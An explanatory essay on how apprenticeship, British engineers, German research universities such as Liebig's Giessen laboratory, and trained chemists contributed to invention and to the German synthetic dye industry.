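# Research universities, doctoral training and engineering schools as producers of inventors

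## How did people become inventors before schools trained them?

Research universities and engineering schools train most of the world's professional researchers and engineers. At a research university, professors do original research and teach students by having them do it too. A student earns a doctorate (PhD) by completing a piece of original research under a supervisor. Engineering schools teach the mathematics, science and design methods behind machines, structures and industrial processes. Both kinds of institution grew large in the nineteenth century, above all in Germany and then in the United States.

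Economists are interested in research universities and engineering schools because, in many models of growth, technology advances faster when more people work on it. If these schools added to the number of capable inventors, they may also have increased growth. But the time needed to train a researcher may have slowed growth if it takes decades. AI systems now do part of researchers' work, and a trained system can be copied without training each copy.

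The stock of researchers (everyone able to do the work at a given moment) is easily confused with the flow (the newcomers who join in a year). A country with 10,000 engineers, each with a working life of forty years, needs 250 new ones a year to replace those who retire. If it doubles the intake to 500, it has 10,250 engineers after the first year and takes forty years to reach 20,000.

Britain had very little technical schooling during its Industrial Revolution, the wave of new machines and processes that began around 1760. Some patentees were gentlemen who invented for amusement and perhaps hoped to make some money on the side. A larger group ran workshops and factories and improved the equipment of their own trade, as when a textile manufacturer patented a textile machine. *The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon, 2022) calls this group manufacturer-inventors, and in the middle of the eighteenth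 century they produced most of Britain's mechanical inventions. Other inventors were mechanics who learned at work, such as the railway engineer George Stephenson.

Joseph Bramah's career shows how a man could move gradually from a trade into full-time invention without a diploma. He trained as a carpenter and installed water closets. In his patents of 1778, 1783 and 1784 he called himself a cabinet maker, and from 1785 to 1793 an engine maker. In his 1795 patent for the hydraulic press he called himself an "engineer", and he kept that title through eleven more patents, including ones for a beer engine, a planing machine, a machine for numbering banknotes and a fountain pen.

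### Learning beside a master

Most skilled mechanics had served an apprenticeship, in which a young person learned a trade by practising it beside a master, who often took a fee. Mokyr's *Economics of Apprenticeship* (2018) treats this as a way of passing on tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by practising beside an expert. Engineers also needed knowledge that could be written down. James Watt, known for his steam engine, thought an engineer had to know drawing, geometry, algebra, arithmetic and the elements of mechanics. A determined reader could learn most of this from print.

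Puddlers stirred molten iron in a furnace to turn it into wrought iron, a skill nobody could learn from print. They learned it "by doing, not by talking", a phrase Meisenzahl and Mokyr quote in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (2012). Foreign governments seem to have understood that skilled workers held such knowledge. Industrial spies came to look at British ironworks, but the French state also tried to recruit the workmen. John Holker moved a number of skilled Lancashire men to the cotton industry of Rouen, and in 1756 he became France's inspector-general of foreign manufactures, with orders to recruit more. British law forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824, but many went anyway.

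Apprenticeship could grow when industry needed it to. A statute of 1563 regulated it, but the law left out many mechanical trades and people often ignored it. The English guilds were also too weak to keep newcomers out. *Skill Choice and Skill Complementarity in Eighteenth Century England* (2015) reports that between 1710 and 1772 both the number of apprentices and their share among fifteen-year-olds rose in response to inventions, most strongly in the highly skilled mechanical trades.

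Ben Zeev, Mokyr and van der Beek (2017), in *Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution*, found that the supply of English apprentices was elastic. When demand for skilled workers rose, the yearly number of apprentices rose considerably. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because new machines may have created work for young millwrights, or a larger number of young millwrights may have come up with the machines. Economists often address this problem with an instrument, an outside event that shifts the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it. If the outcome changes when the instrument does, the supposed cause must be responsible. The paper applied this method to yearly apprenticeships from 1710 to 1805, alongside a statistical model of how shocks play out over time. Fees also suggest that supply was elastic, since masters in the high-skill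 trades did not charge relatively more over the long run, although one would expect them to if places had been scarce.

### The people who made inventions work

Meisenzahl and Mokyr think these craftsmen explain much of Britain's lead. They distinguish major inventors, who open up something new, from "tweakers", who debug, improve and adapt it, and from implementers, who can build, install and run the equipment but are not creative themselves. Each group depends on the others. Watt, for example, complained in 1765 that smith-work was his main hindrance in erecting engines, and he later relied on the ironmaster John Wilkinson to bore his cylinders accurately enough. The Continent also had excellent inventors, but several of their inventions, including the continuous paper-making machine and food canning, were first applied in Britain, presumably because the people who could make them work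 were there.

On this account, the workers who mattered were the top 3 to 5 percent of the labour force by skill, tens of thousands of mechanics, millwrights, instrument makers and similar craftsmen. The average worker's education hardly mattered, and many factory hands could not read as late as 1850. Most of the skilled workers left no record, but Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected 759 who did, born between 1660 and 1830: 758 men and Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone. Of those whose education they could establish, two-thirds had served an apprenticeship. About a quarter had attended a university, where, at least in England, they probably learned little of technical use. The mix barely changed over time, with the university share slipping from 27 percent of those born before 1800 to 24 percent of those born later. Seventy-two famous figures in the sample, including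 Watt and Arkwright, had much the same background as the rest.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The sources don't record an education for about two people in five. Mowery (2012) objects in *Comment on "The Rate and Direction of Invention"* that the biographical dictionaries include only people who succeeded. Nobody knows how many others served an apprenticeship, tried to improve a machine and failed, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how much apprenticeship added to inventiveness. Mowery also doubts that the data support the distinction between tweakers and inventors, since the famous inventors come from the same list, and he notes that a claim about Britain's comparative advantage needs figures from other countries. The data still show that hundreds of people made useful improvements to the leading technologies of the age, and that most of those whose training is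 on record did so without a university education.

### A profession without a school

Historians tracking invention over a century and a half mostly count patents, which is a rough measure because many patents were for useless things and many useful inventions were never patented. Of Meisenzahl and Mokyr's 759 people, 40 percent never took out a patent, with the share ranging from 19 percent in textiles to 65 percent among instrument makers. John Smeaton, the most influential civil engineer of his century, took out only one. Changes in the law also affect the count. When Parliament cut the cost of patenting in 1852, the yearly number rose from several hundred to several thousand. Patenting also depended on how inventors made their money. A manufacturer could profit from an improvement by keeping it secret, while a person who lived by selling designs needed a legal title to sell. A rise in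 patents by specialists may therefore overstate the rise in their inventions, although parts of the engineering profession disliked patents, which would have the opposite effect.

Hanlon linked more than 11,000 British patents from 1700 to 1849 by hand to 8,328 individual inventors and sorted the inventors by the occupation they gave. Engineers held almost no patents before 1760, about 10 percent by 1800–10 and 20 percent by the 1840s. In the 1860s, for which he added later records, their share was just under 30 percent, more than any other occupation. No other group grew in this way. Engineers are also prominent in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, which does not depend on patents. Among people born in the first half of the nineteenth century whom it lists under science or technology, about one in five was an engineer.

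Engineers also patented more per person, and in more fields. The British Patent Office sorted inventions into 147 technology categories. Hanlon's averages for some of the main groups are as follows.

| Occupation, 1700–1849 | Patents per inventor | Technology categories per inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2.07 | 2.46 |
| Esquires | 1.73 | 1.90 |
| Chemical manufacturers | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| Gentry | 1.57 | 1.82 |
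| Machinery and tool makers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Textile manufacturers | 1.46 | 1.39 |

Inventors averaged 1.52 patents each. Engineers patented more than other inventors in every twenty-year period from 1770, and their lead hardly shrinks when Hanlon compares people who worked in the same technology. Engineers also patented in more categories because they had more patents; a single patent by an engineer did not typically span more categories than anyone else's.

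Quality is harder to judge, so Hanlon tries several measures. After 1852 the owner of a patent had to pay £50 at three years and £100 at seven to keep it in force. A full-time worker then earned about £33 a year. Only 18 percent of patents were renewed at three years, and those with an engineer among the inventors were renewed about 4.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar ones. Engineers were also more likely than other patentees to show a patented invention at the Great Exhibition of 1851. Their patents score higher on an index of how often contemporary and modern writers mention a patent. But the difference is too small to distinguish from chance when the index includes only contemporary writers, so some of it may reflect the taste of later historians.

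Talented people may simply have started calling themselves engineers. To test this, Hanlon compares the same inventors before and after they adopted the title. Afterwards they worked with partners more often and filed about 0.25 more patents a year, against an average of 0.32. That figure is too high, because a person could enter the record as an engineer only by filing a patent. When Hanlon leaves out the first year, the gain falls to 0.07, which he considers too low. Fouka, in a discussion of *The Rise of the Engineer*, asks whether the new label followed a rise in output, and whether "engineer" was simply the word for any productive inventor with wide interests. The comparison does not rule this out, since a man whose inventions had begun to sell had good reason to change what he called himself.

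By 1800 Britain had people who invented and designed for a living, and they had not trained at engineering schools. Hanlon observes that engineering education lagged behind the profession. Engineers who held patents had most often served an apprenticeship, commonly as a carpenter or joiner, and others had started as millwrights, watchmakers or surveyors. They were less likely than other inventors to have any formal higher education, and they learned what theory they knew largely through private study.

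In Britain, civil engineers increasingly learned by training under experienced ones. Between 1600 and 1760, people who had never run a major project took charge of roughly 75 percent of the country's large works. Parliament gave Westminster Bridge, the most expensive project of its day, to Charles Labelye, who had never even assisted on a major project. After 1760 the first-timers' share was about 35 percent, and more than half of the engineers in charge had trained under an experienced colleague. Smeaton ran eighteen major projects between 1750 and 1800 and trained five engineers who later ran their own. One of them, William Jessop, trained or went into partnership with seven more. Because each firm could take only so many assistants, the number of new engineers depended on how many experienced ones there were.

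Hanlon also offers a model of why specialists appeared when they did. At first, people think of improvements only as a by-product of making things. To become full-time inventors, they must first spend time learning the skills, which isn't worthwhile while little is known. Accidental discoveries slowly add to knowledge until specialising becomes worthwhile, provided that the skills can be learned quickly enough and the law lets inventors profit. Specialists then produce ideas faster than people did while making things, and growth speeds up. Fouka points out that the model treats research as either a full-time job or nothing, while many real patentees seem to have been part-timers. The model shows only that professional invention could have launched modern growth.

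### The French comparison

Comparing places can also help separate cause from correlation. If the number of inventors followed the same trend in two similar regions until one gained a school, and then diverged, the school is a likely reason, provided nothing else changed in only one of them. Britain and France make a loose comparison of this kind, because France had the engineering schools. The École des Ponts et Chaussées dated from 1747 and the École Polytechnique from 1794.

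Hanlon examined 11,804 French patents from 1791 to 1843. The engineers among the inventors resembled British engineers in that they filed nearly one more patent per person than other inventors, applied for longer protection and worked in more fields. But their share did not rise sharply. Manufacturer-inventors dominated French patenting throughout, and many of the engineers were based abroad. Inventors based in Britain made up 5.8 percent of those patenting in France and 11.7 percent of the engineers. Hanlon argues that the French state directed its schools towards public works, largely for military purposes, while British engineers made their living from what they could sell. He adds that Britain had more skilled craftsmen to build new designs. The two countries differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered most, and Fouka notes that their total innovation was not very different.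 Still, the French case suggests that government-founded engineering schools do not always produce industrial inventors.

Other countries did not soon follow Britain's path either. *Inventing modern invention*, a study of more than 1.6 million American patents, finds that engineers and teams did not rapidly replace craftsmen in the United States until the early 1920s.

Hanlon takes his theme from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in *Science and the Modern World* (1925) that the nineteenth century's greatest invention was "the invention of the method of invention". Hanlon applies the line to British engineers, but Whitehead credited the method chiefly to the Germans, who had worked out how to produce professionals deliberately. In their technical schools and universities, he wrote, progress no longer had to wait for "the occasional genius". In the same chapter, *The Nineteenth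 Century*, he grants that England, with its energetic middle class, was first to realise the possibilities of modern technology.

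## How did German universities make research teachable?

In the eighteenth century German universities taught mainly theology and law, and enrolment was falling. Governments kept them going because they needed clergymen, judges, officials and physicians. A professor could do research but was not required to, and people expected new knowledge to come from the academies. By the middle of the nineteenth century foreigners were travelling to the same universities for the best scientific training available.

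*The Research University, Invention, and Industry* (Dittmar and Meisenzahl, 2022) traces the change to the French Revolution and Napoleon's invasion of Germany. The Revolution turned many German intellectuals towards science, and military defeat gave governments a reason to rebuild. Under the Treaty of Tilsit in 1807, Prussia lost half its territory, including Halle, home of its main university. It founded a replacement in Berlin in 1809, where teaching began in 1810. Other universities had already begun to change. Jena set up an independent chair of chemistry in 1789. In 1802 a Jena professor opened an institute for physics and mechanics, having noticed that mechanics were coming to his lectures to learn the science behind their trade. Leipzig had a chemical laboratory by 1804.

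### What the reformers intended

Wilhelm von Humboldt, the classical scholar who ran Prussia's education department when it founded the Berlin university, thought professors and students should pursue knowledge together and treat it as unfinished. His word for it, *Wissenschaft*, covers any systematic study, including Greek grammar and chemistry. The purpose for students was *Bildung*, the formation of a cultivated person, and Humboldt had no plan to train inventors. The university also spent little on science at first. In 1834 the natural sciences received 3 percent of its budget, about what 28 skilled workers earned in a year.

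The practices that made research teachable developed over several decades, and some owed little to Humboldt. He never finished his memorandum on the new university, and it stayed in the archives until around 1900, when admirers began to treat it as the founding document of German research. The "Humboldtian model" they described included large laboratories, specialised doctorates and generous state grants, most of which arrived long after he had left office.

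One way German universities made research teachable was the seminar, which began in the late eighteenth century to train schoolteachers in classical philology. Each student worked on a text himself and defended his reading in front of the professor and the other students, much as a scholar would, whereas in a lecture he listened. Bonn extended seminars to the natural sciences in 1825, and German universities opened many more seminars and research institutes over the following years.

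Careers also began to depend on research. The state appointed professors, and ministries increasingly chose people for what they had published, sometimes against the wishes of the faculty. The chemist Justus Liebig got his post at the small university of Giessen this way in 1824, as Morrell (1972) recounts in *The Chemist Breeders*. He was 21, with an irregular education and a joint paper with the French chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac. Alexander von Humboldt, Wilhelm's brother and a famous naturalist, pressed his case, and the Grand Duke of Hesse appointed him without consulting the university's professors. Several states ran universities and competed for well-known professors, who could therefore bargain. Liebig turned down St Petersburg in 1837 and Vienna in 1840, and his salary rose from 800 florins (£69) in 1833 to 3,200 florins (£275) in 1841.

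The doctorate changed more slowly. Under the old system, a candidate defended a dissertation in a public disputation, and often the presiding professor had written it. The new ideal was for the candidate to write it himself and discover something new. Universities did not always hold to this. Erlangen gave Liebig his doctorate in his absence in 1823, and Munday (1995), in *Sturm und Dung*, says he bought it without writing a dissertation. At Giessen, a student could later earn a PhD with one to three years of work, depending on how fast his research went and what he already knew, but the university also gave honorary ones. As late as 1889, a chemist could take a doctorate at Heidelberg without doing independent research. So a German PhD from this period does not reliably show that its holder could do research.

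### Liebig's laboratory at Giessen

Liebig taught at Giessen from 1824 to 1852. Students had already been working in laboratories at the École Polytechnique in Paris since 1795 and at Göttingen since 1810, and private schools of pharmacy and mining also taught practical work, as Times Higher Education's *Prussian animated by English sewage* notes in reviewing a biography of Liebig. But at Giessen, large numbers of ordinary students went all the way from their first exercises to published research.

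The traditional apprenticeship no longer taught future pharmacists enough chemistry, and a full university education cost too much. In the 1820s Liebig and some colleagues therefore opened a private institute for pharmacists and manufacturers. Most of its first students were training for pharmacy. A member of the university senate objected that the university existed to train servants of the state, and that soap boilers, brewers, dyers and vinegar makers should pay for their own education. According to ChemistryViews, a chemistry magazine, Liebig persuaded the chancellor to take the institute into the university in 1833.

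Liebig was also lenient about admissions. The university in principle required a leaving certificate from the *Gymnasium*, the classical secondary school, but most of his laboratory students lacked one. His colleagues thought this would ruin standards. Between 1830 and 1836, however, total enrolment at Giessen fell from about 500 to about 300, while Liebig's registered students rose from about 10 to 20, and by 1843 he had about 65. His colleagues needed the fees and gradually gave way.

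New students began with analysis. The Italian chemist Ascanio Sobrero, whose account appears in the Gesellschaft Deutscher Chemiker's *Justus von Liebig* (2003), remembered about four months of daily exercises in separating increasingly difficult mixtures. Students then learned to prepare pure substances in good yield from raw materials before Liebig let them start research. Assistants did most of the teaching of beginners, and two of them, Heinrich Will and Remigius Fresenius, turned the exercises into textbooks that other laboratories could use. From 1839, a course of eight or nine months, six full days a week, cost 78 florins, or less than £7. The Royal College of Chemistry in London charged £25 for tuition alone in 1845.

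The students also had an instrument that let them do useful work quickly. To study an organic compound, a chemist first had to know how much carbon, hydrogen and oxygen it contained. Before 1830 only a few experts, such as Gay-Lussac and the Swede Jöns Jacob Berzelius, could measure this accurately. Berzelius burned the substance, collected the gas over mercury and floated a small vessel of potash in it to absorb the carbon dioxide, which took great skill and a long wait. Liebig passed the gases through a tube of calcium chloride to absorb the water, then through five connected glass bulbs of potash solution to absorb all the carbon dioxide. The chemist only had to weigh the tube and the bulbs before and after burning the substance.

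The last step is to calculate the composition from the weights. Suppose a student burns one gram of grape sugar, and the bulbs gain 1.467 grams of carbon dioxide and the tube 0.600 grams of water. Carbon makes up 12/44 of the weight of carbon dioxide, so the sugar held 0.400 grams of carbon. Hydrogen makes up 2/18 of the weight of water, which gives 0.067 grams. The remaining 0.533 grams must be oxygen. Dividing the three weights by the atomic weights 12, 1 and 16 gives a ratio of one carbon atom to two hydrogens to one oxygen. Compounds containing nitrogen needed a separate measurement, which Liebig struggled with until Will and another pupil found a reliable method in 1841.

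Liebig boasted in 1838 that his laboratory had made 72 analyses in three months without one failure, while Berzelius had needed eighteen months for 21, which makes Liebig's rate about twenty times as fast. The Gesellschaft Deutscher Chemiker gives Berzelius 13 analyses in eight months, which would make it about fifteen times. Both figures probably overstate the advantage of the apparatus, because Liebig was counting the work of many people. But he could use so many people only because a beginner could get a reliable result. At its height the laboratory made about 400 analyses a year.

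Research training grew out of this, apparently without much of a plan. In the early years Liebig gave his few doctoral students small questions left over from his own work. Once he had the apparatus, students could supply him with data. Around 1835 to 1837, when other duties kept him from the bench, he began to divide whole fields among his best students, and by 1840 six of them had carried out a large study of fats together. He later recalled that he gave these advanced students no real instruction. Each morning they reported what they had done the day before and what they meant to do next, and Liebig agreed or objected. They also learned from each other, since each followed the others' work.

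Liebig let students publish under their own names in the journal he edited, the *Annalen der Pharmacie* (later the *Annalen der Chemie und Pharmacie*). By 1846, fifteen of them had published 32 papers there in a single year.

Some of this success may have been peculiar to organic chemistry. *Origins and Spread of the 'Giessen Model' in University Science* argues that historians have paid too little attention to the discovery of isomers, compounds with the same composition but different properties. Silver fulminate, for example, explodes, while its isomer silver cyanate does not. Chemists therefore had to work out how the parts of a compound fitted together, which meant making and analysing many related substances and reasoning with formulas on paper. This work was easy to divide among students. The Giessen model would presumably have been harder to copy in a science without such a supply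 of small, related problems.

How many researchers Liebig's laboratory at Giessen trained depends on who counts as a researcher. Christoph Meinel, a historian of chemistry quoted by ChemistryViews, puts the total at about 700 students and 30 visiting scholars. Büttner's *Gießener Schüler Justus von Liebigs mit späteren Tätigkeiten in der Medizin* cites similar figures from the historian Joseph Fruton, who counted more than 700 students of chemistry or pharmacy between 1830 and 1850, more than 300 of whom took part in research. Munday says that only about a fifth of the students worked on organic chemistry problems that Liebig had suggested and directed, which would be around 140 people. The number of doctorates is uncertain, but if everyone who earned one had done research, there cannot have been many more than 300, excluding honorary ones. More than half of Liebig's students came for something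 other than a research career.

### Why one research school multiplied and another did not

A research school is a professor's group of students who learn shared methods and work on related problems. To find out what such a school needs, Morrell compares Liebig with Thomas Thomson, who opened a teaching laboratory at the University of Glasgow in 1818. Thomson was ambitious and well known, and he had a research programme. He wanted to show that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, and later to determine the composition of every known mineral. By the late 1830s his school was falling apart, while Liebig's was the best in the world.

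Thomson had no technique like Liebig's. His methods were unreliable, and in 1827 Berzelius more or less accused him of inventing his results. Thomson then moved on to minerals, which many excellent analysts were already studying. A student in Glasgow could work carefully for years and find little that anyone needed to know.

He also treated his students' results as his own. He acknowledged their help but published most of the analyses in two books under his name alone. The journal that printed his papers closed in 1826, and between 1827 and 1835 he had to spread 19 papers over nine journals. Few of his students had published work to support an application for a chair.

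Funding also differed, less for buildings than for running costs. Glasgow spent about £5,000 on a new chemistry building in 1831, although it rented out the lower floors, while Liebig's new laboratory of 1839 cost a little over £1,000. But Thomson always paid for materials and assistants himself, so each extra student could cost him money. From 1839 the Hessian government covered the expenses of up to fifteen of Liebig's laboratory students, so he could keep his fees low and still expand. In 1839–40 Thomson had four students in his laboratory and could not afford an assistant.

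Liebig also found posts for his pupils, who then ran their own laboratories in the same way, and this made the school multiply. If a few pupils of each professor start schools of their own, the number of schools can grow with every academic generation. Otherwise, each professor adds only as many people as he can teach himself. Thomson sent several of his best students, including his son, to Giessen, and when Thomson died, one of Liebig's pupils took his chair.

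Morrell admits that his list of conditions is partly an idealised description of Liebig's success. With only two schools and so many differences between them, nobody can say which difference was decisive. Liebig was also 30 years younger than Thomson, who was 58 when he got his new laboratory. By all accounts Liebig was far better loved too, and his student August Wilhelm Hofmann was still comparing him to a great general decades later.

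Thomson looks better when judged by the people he trained for industry. His pupils managed chemical works, dye works and calico-printing factories around Glasgow. John Tennent, for example, spent three years in the laboratory and then ran an alum works, a chrome works and a plant that made chemicals from gas tar. Thomson complained that he lost his most promising students to business. Liebig, who had seen the factories, credited Thomson and his former pupil Thomas Graham with Glasgow's chemical industry. Munday similarly thinks historians of Giessen have overrated the research school and neglected the many students who went into industry and government. A laboratory could therefore be useful to manufacturers without producing many researchers, at least while the work mainly required sound analysis.

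### Giessen abroad

In 1845 a group of British landowners, manufacturers, physicians and mine operators, with Prince Albert's support, founded the Royal College of Chemistry in London on the Giessen model. Hofmann came over to direct it. His course was meant to lead from lectures through analysis to original research in the third year, but the college depended on private subscribers, who expected it to test samples for them and give advice. About half the students stayed for only one semester, to learn a technique they needed for their work. Chemistry World's *How two German chemists shaped chemistry education and research in Britain* quotes the historian Robert Bud, who thinks Hofmann adapted the Giessen model to London more than he copied it, with more weight on practical technique. Still, one of his students, William Henry Perkin, made the first aniline dye by accident. Meinel says that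 by 1865 Liebig's pupils had filled almost all the newly created chemistry professorships in Britain.

Other chemists in Germany were working out how to run such a laboratory without relying on Liebig's personality. Hermann Kolbe argued that a few gifted students would learn however they were taught, but that the method made a great difference for the majority. From 1863, his students at Marburg did at least 110 analyses in their first practical course, went on to quantitative work and organic preparations, and repeated a large published investigation. Towards the end of their fourth semester they started on their own problems, which Kolbe chose to fit a common programme. Hofmann returned to Germany in 1865 and took this further in Berlin, where he personally supervised more than 200 doctoral dissertations. By then dye firms were beginning to hire chemists trained this way.

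Rising enrollment strained the arrangement. Between 1871 and 1911 the number of science students at German universities rose more than sevenfold, from 987 to 7,286, while the number of full professors in the sciences rose by only 56 percent. Professors increasingly left the early courses to assistants, and critics complained of "doctor factories".

Americans went to Germany because they could not get this training at home. Jones (2012) explains in *Contrasting mentors for English-speaking chemistry students in Germany in the nineteenth century* that chemistry teaching at Harvard, Yale, Oxford and Cambridge consisted mainly of lectures. Liebig had 16 or 17 American students, depending on the count. One of them, Eben Horsford, studied at Giessen in 1844–45, became a professor at Harvard in 1847 and later invented a baking powder, which he made in his own factory and sold in large quantities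 to the Union army.

Yale awarded the first American PhDs in 1861. Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, which opened in 1876, made graduate study its main purpose. Its president, Daniel Coit Gilman, offered fellowships to attract advanced students and looked for professors who would publish. The first professor of chemistry, Ira Remsen, had taken his doctorate at Göttingen. He set up a research laboratory and in 1879 founded the *American Chemical Journal*, so that his students, like Liebig's, had somewhere to publish. Other American universities soon built graduate schools, usually on top of an undergraduate college, whereas German universities had no separate graduate level.

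### Did universities bring industry with them?

None of this proves that universities made Germany more inventive, since industry might have grown anyway. Dittmar and Meisenzahl tested this with data on 2,254 German towns and cities from 1760 to 1899. They used an encyclopedia of German towns that records when a paper mill, machine factory or other establishment opened or was present, and counted each record as one manufacturing event. They then compared the half of the towns nearest to a university, those within about 60 kilometres, with the half farther away.

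| Period | Events near universities | Events far from universities | Towns with any event, near | Towns with any event, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1799 | 181 | 186 | 10% | 12% |
| 1800–1859 | 1,427 | 988 | 44% | 36% |
| 1860–1899 | 785 | 708 | 30% | 30% |

Towns near universities had no advantage before 1800 but pulled ahead afterwards. Because the periods differ in length, the figures here are events per town per twenty years. Near universities the rate rose from 0.08 before 1800 to 0.42 in 1800–1859, while farther away it rose from 0.08 to 0.29. The rise near universities was therefore larger by 0.13. Dittmar and Meisenzahl's main estimate, which allows for permanent differences between towns and for changes that affected all of them, is 0.14. This is large, about half the average of 0.27 events over the whole period. After 1860 the estimate falls to 0.07.

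It seems unlikely that governments had put universities where business was about to boom, because most of the universities were centuries old and stood in small towns. When Dittmar and Meisenzahl leave out the places where a university's opening or closing changed the distance, the estimate rises to 0.18. Railways cannot explain the early shift either, since Germany had none before the late 1830s and the estimate for the years up to 1839 is still 0.13. It hardly changes when they also allow for coal, earlier manufacturing, laws on free enterprise and advanced secondary schools. Those schools tended to appear after manufacturing had increased, so they look more like a result of growth than a cause.

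Accounting for territory changes the estimate more. German states reformed their laws at different times, and French rule changed some regions more than others. When Dittmar and Meisenzahl compare towns only within each of 44 territories, the estimate halves to 0.07, though it remains statistically significant. The drop seems to reflect differences between regions. Something else that favoured university towns within a territory could account for part of the rest.

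Other data support this. New manufacturing near universities tended to be in industries where university-educated people had made at least half of the inventions. In Saxony, then Germany's leading industrial region, 38 towns gained factories or workshops between 1800 and 1830, and the share that were mechanised was 37 percentage points higher in towns near a university. The Saxon result is the weakest, because the number of towns is small and Dittmar and Meisenzahl had to infer mechanisation from how a source described each establishment, so that "cotton machine spinning" counts as mechanised and "cotton spinning" does not. Saxony's one university was also in Leipzig, a major trading city, which makes it hard to separate the university's effect from the market's.

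International juries awarded the prizes at the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, so the prizes offer a check on quality. Among 1,418 exhibits from German towns, 38 percent of those from towns near universities won an award, compared with 24 percent of those from towns farther away. These rates are close to those of Belgium and Spain, respectively. Towns near universities did not send significantly more exhibits that failed to win, so the difference was mainly in the number of award-winning exhibits.

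Many economic historians date German industrialisation to the 1840s and 1850s, when railways, coal and heavy industry grew rapidly with the help of large banks. Dittmar and Meisenzahl reply that this view rests mostly on studies of railways and heavy industry, with few figures from before 1840. But their data count establishments, so a small tannery counts the same as an ironworks. Manufacturing could have spread early to many towns near universities while most of the growth in output came later. Their estimates are also compatible with the older account, since a railway connection is associated with 0.24 more events per town, and being near coal begins to matter after 1840.

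The early date also makes it hard to credit the doctorate. Manufacturing had shifted towards universities before 1840, but Liebig's research group formed only after 1835, and few students anywhere had yet trained as researchers. Lectures open to craftsmen, workshops for scientific instruments and graduates who went into business are more likely causes. In 1820, four years before Liebig came to Giessen, the university-educated chemist Ernst August Geitner developed chromium dyes at Schneeberg in Saxony, where he also set up a chemical factory.

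## How did trained chemists become industrial inventors?

The synthetic dye industry began in 1857, about twenty years after Liebig formed his research group, and its larger German firms were among the first companies to employ chemists solely to invent. Before 1857, dyers got their colours mostly from plants and a few animals, and it took 12,000 molluscs to make one gram of Tyrian purple.

In 1856 the 18-year-old William Henry Perkin was trying to make the malaria drug quinine at the Royal College of Chemistry when he got a purple substance instead. He left the college against Hofmann's advice and opened a factory with his father and brother. His raw material came from coal tar, a waste product of making gas for street lamps. Tar contains benzene, which a chemist can turn into nitrobenzene, then into aniline and finally into the purple dye. Perkin couldn't buy nitrobenzene or aniline, so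 he had to work out how to make both in bulk, partly by using iron vessels where laboratories used glass.

Five French firms entered the dye industry in 1858, and for the industry's first five years all the new dyes came from Britain and France. Hofmann expected Britain to become "the greatest colour producing country in the world". Meanwhile, German firms copied British and French dyes and looked for cheaper ways to make them. Murmann (2002), in *The Coevolution of Industries and National Institutions*, puts Germany's share of the world market at about 50 percent by 1870 and about 85 percent in 1914. Other estimates for 1914 range from 75 to 90 percent, depending partly on whether they include German plants abroad.

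Raw materials don't explain Germany's lead in synthetic dyes. Britain mined about six times as much coal as Germany in 1859 and was still ahead in 1913, and German dye makers imported much of their coal tar from Britain. Switzerland had no coal, yet it became the second-largest dye producer. The home market doesn't explain Germany's lead either. Britain had 23 times as many cotton spindles as Germany in 1852 and still had five times as many in 1913. If fashionable customers had been the deciding factor, France should have led the industry.

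### More chemists, more firms

Murmann collected data on every dye firm in the producing countries and found that 284 entered the industry between 1857 and 1914, and that 226 of them had left it by 1914. His figures for three of the countries follow.

| Country | Firms that entered | Firms that failed | Firms left in 1914 | World market share, 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 116 | 91 | 25 | about 85% |
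| Britain | 47 | 36 | 11 | 3.1% |
| United States | 35 | 25 | 10 | 1.9% |

German dye start-ups failed about as often as British ones (78 percent against 77), or more often if every change of legal identity counts as a new firm (93 percent against 86). So German founders do not seem to have been better at staying in business. But Germany had many more start-ups, 116 against Britain's 47, and they tried more ways of making and selling dyes. A country with more attempts is likely to end up with more good firms, and its best firms will probably be better too. By 1914 three of the German survivors, Bayer, BASF and Hoechst, each had about 22 percent of the market.

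Murmann thinks Germany had so many start-ups mainly because it had so many chemists. After Napoleon's conquests, German rulers spent more on medical and pharmaceutical education, hoping that a healthier population would supply more soldiers. Students of medicine and pharmacy had to learn chemistry, so the universities appointed more chemistry professors, and some of these, Liebig above all, began to train chemists. Most of the new chemists could not get academic posts and were willing to work for a firm or start one. This began before anyone had made a synthetic dye, so the dye industry cannot have been the reason for the initial supply of chemists.

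In other countries the supply of trained chemists was smaller and easier to interrupt. France had two centres of organic chemistry, in Paris and Lyon. Théophile-Jules Pelouze's private laboratory had trained dozens of industrial chemists, several of whom went into dyes. When he died in 1867 nobody carried on his teaching, and for many years France produced hardly any organic chemists able to start a dye firm. Germany had about thirty university and technical university departments in the field, and when one of its leading centres declined, about seven others remained.

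Britain's early dye industry depended heavily on Hofmann for trained chemists. Almost all its entrepreneurs had come out of his London laboratory, and he advised firms and sent them students until he left for Berlin in 1865. British industry was slow to find another source, partly because manufacturers had done well without graduates and many saw no reason to hire them. In 1902 a survey by the British Association for the Advancement of Science found that only 59 of 502 chemists in the chemical industry were graduates of institutions of higher education. Weak demand gave universities little reason to build large departments of organic chemistry, and firms that wanted good chemists had to look in Germany or Switzerland.

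American universities grew faster than German ones, and the number of chemistry doctorates they awarded rose from 28 in 1890 to 107 in 1914. Virtually none were in synthetic organic chemistry, the branch that dye makers needed, so American firms had to rely on people trained in Germany or Switzerland. One firm, the American Aniline Works, tried to manage with German textbooks and advertised for formulas in English and German trade papers. The English replies were useless, and none came from Germany, where the police had arrested the publisher of the advertisement for helping to steal trade secrets.

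### The surplus

German universities often trained more chemists than the country could employ, which is partly why Heinrich Caro, Carl Alexander Martius, Peter Griess and Otto Witt went to work in Britain. Caro worked at the British dye firm Roberts, Dale & Co. from 1859 to 1866, and Martius from 1863 to 1865. Caro later worked for BASF and Martius for AGFA, a Berlin dye maker, while Witt became a professor in Berlin. As German firms grew and offered better posts, British firms found it hard to attract such chemists without paying more than the German firms did.

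Carl Duisberg, who later ran Bayer, also had trouble finding work after taking his doctorate in 1882. He was unemployed for a while and then accepted a badly paid job as his professor's assistant. According to Bayer's *Carl Duisberg*, the company hired him in 1883, when its chairman was looking for gifted young chemists to "make inventions".

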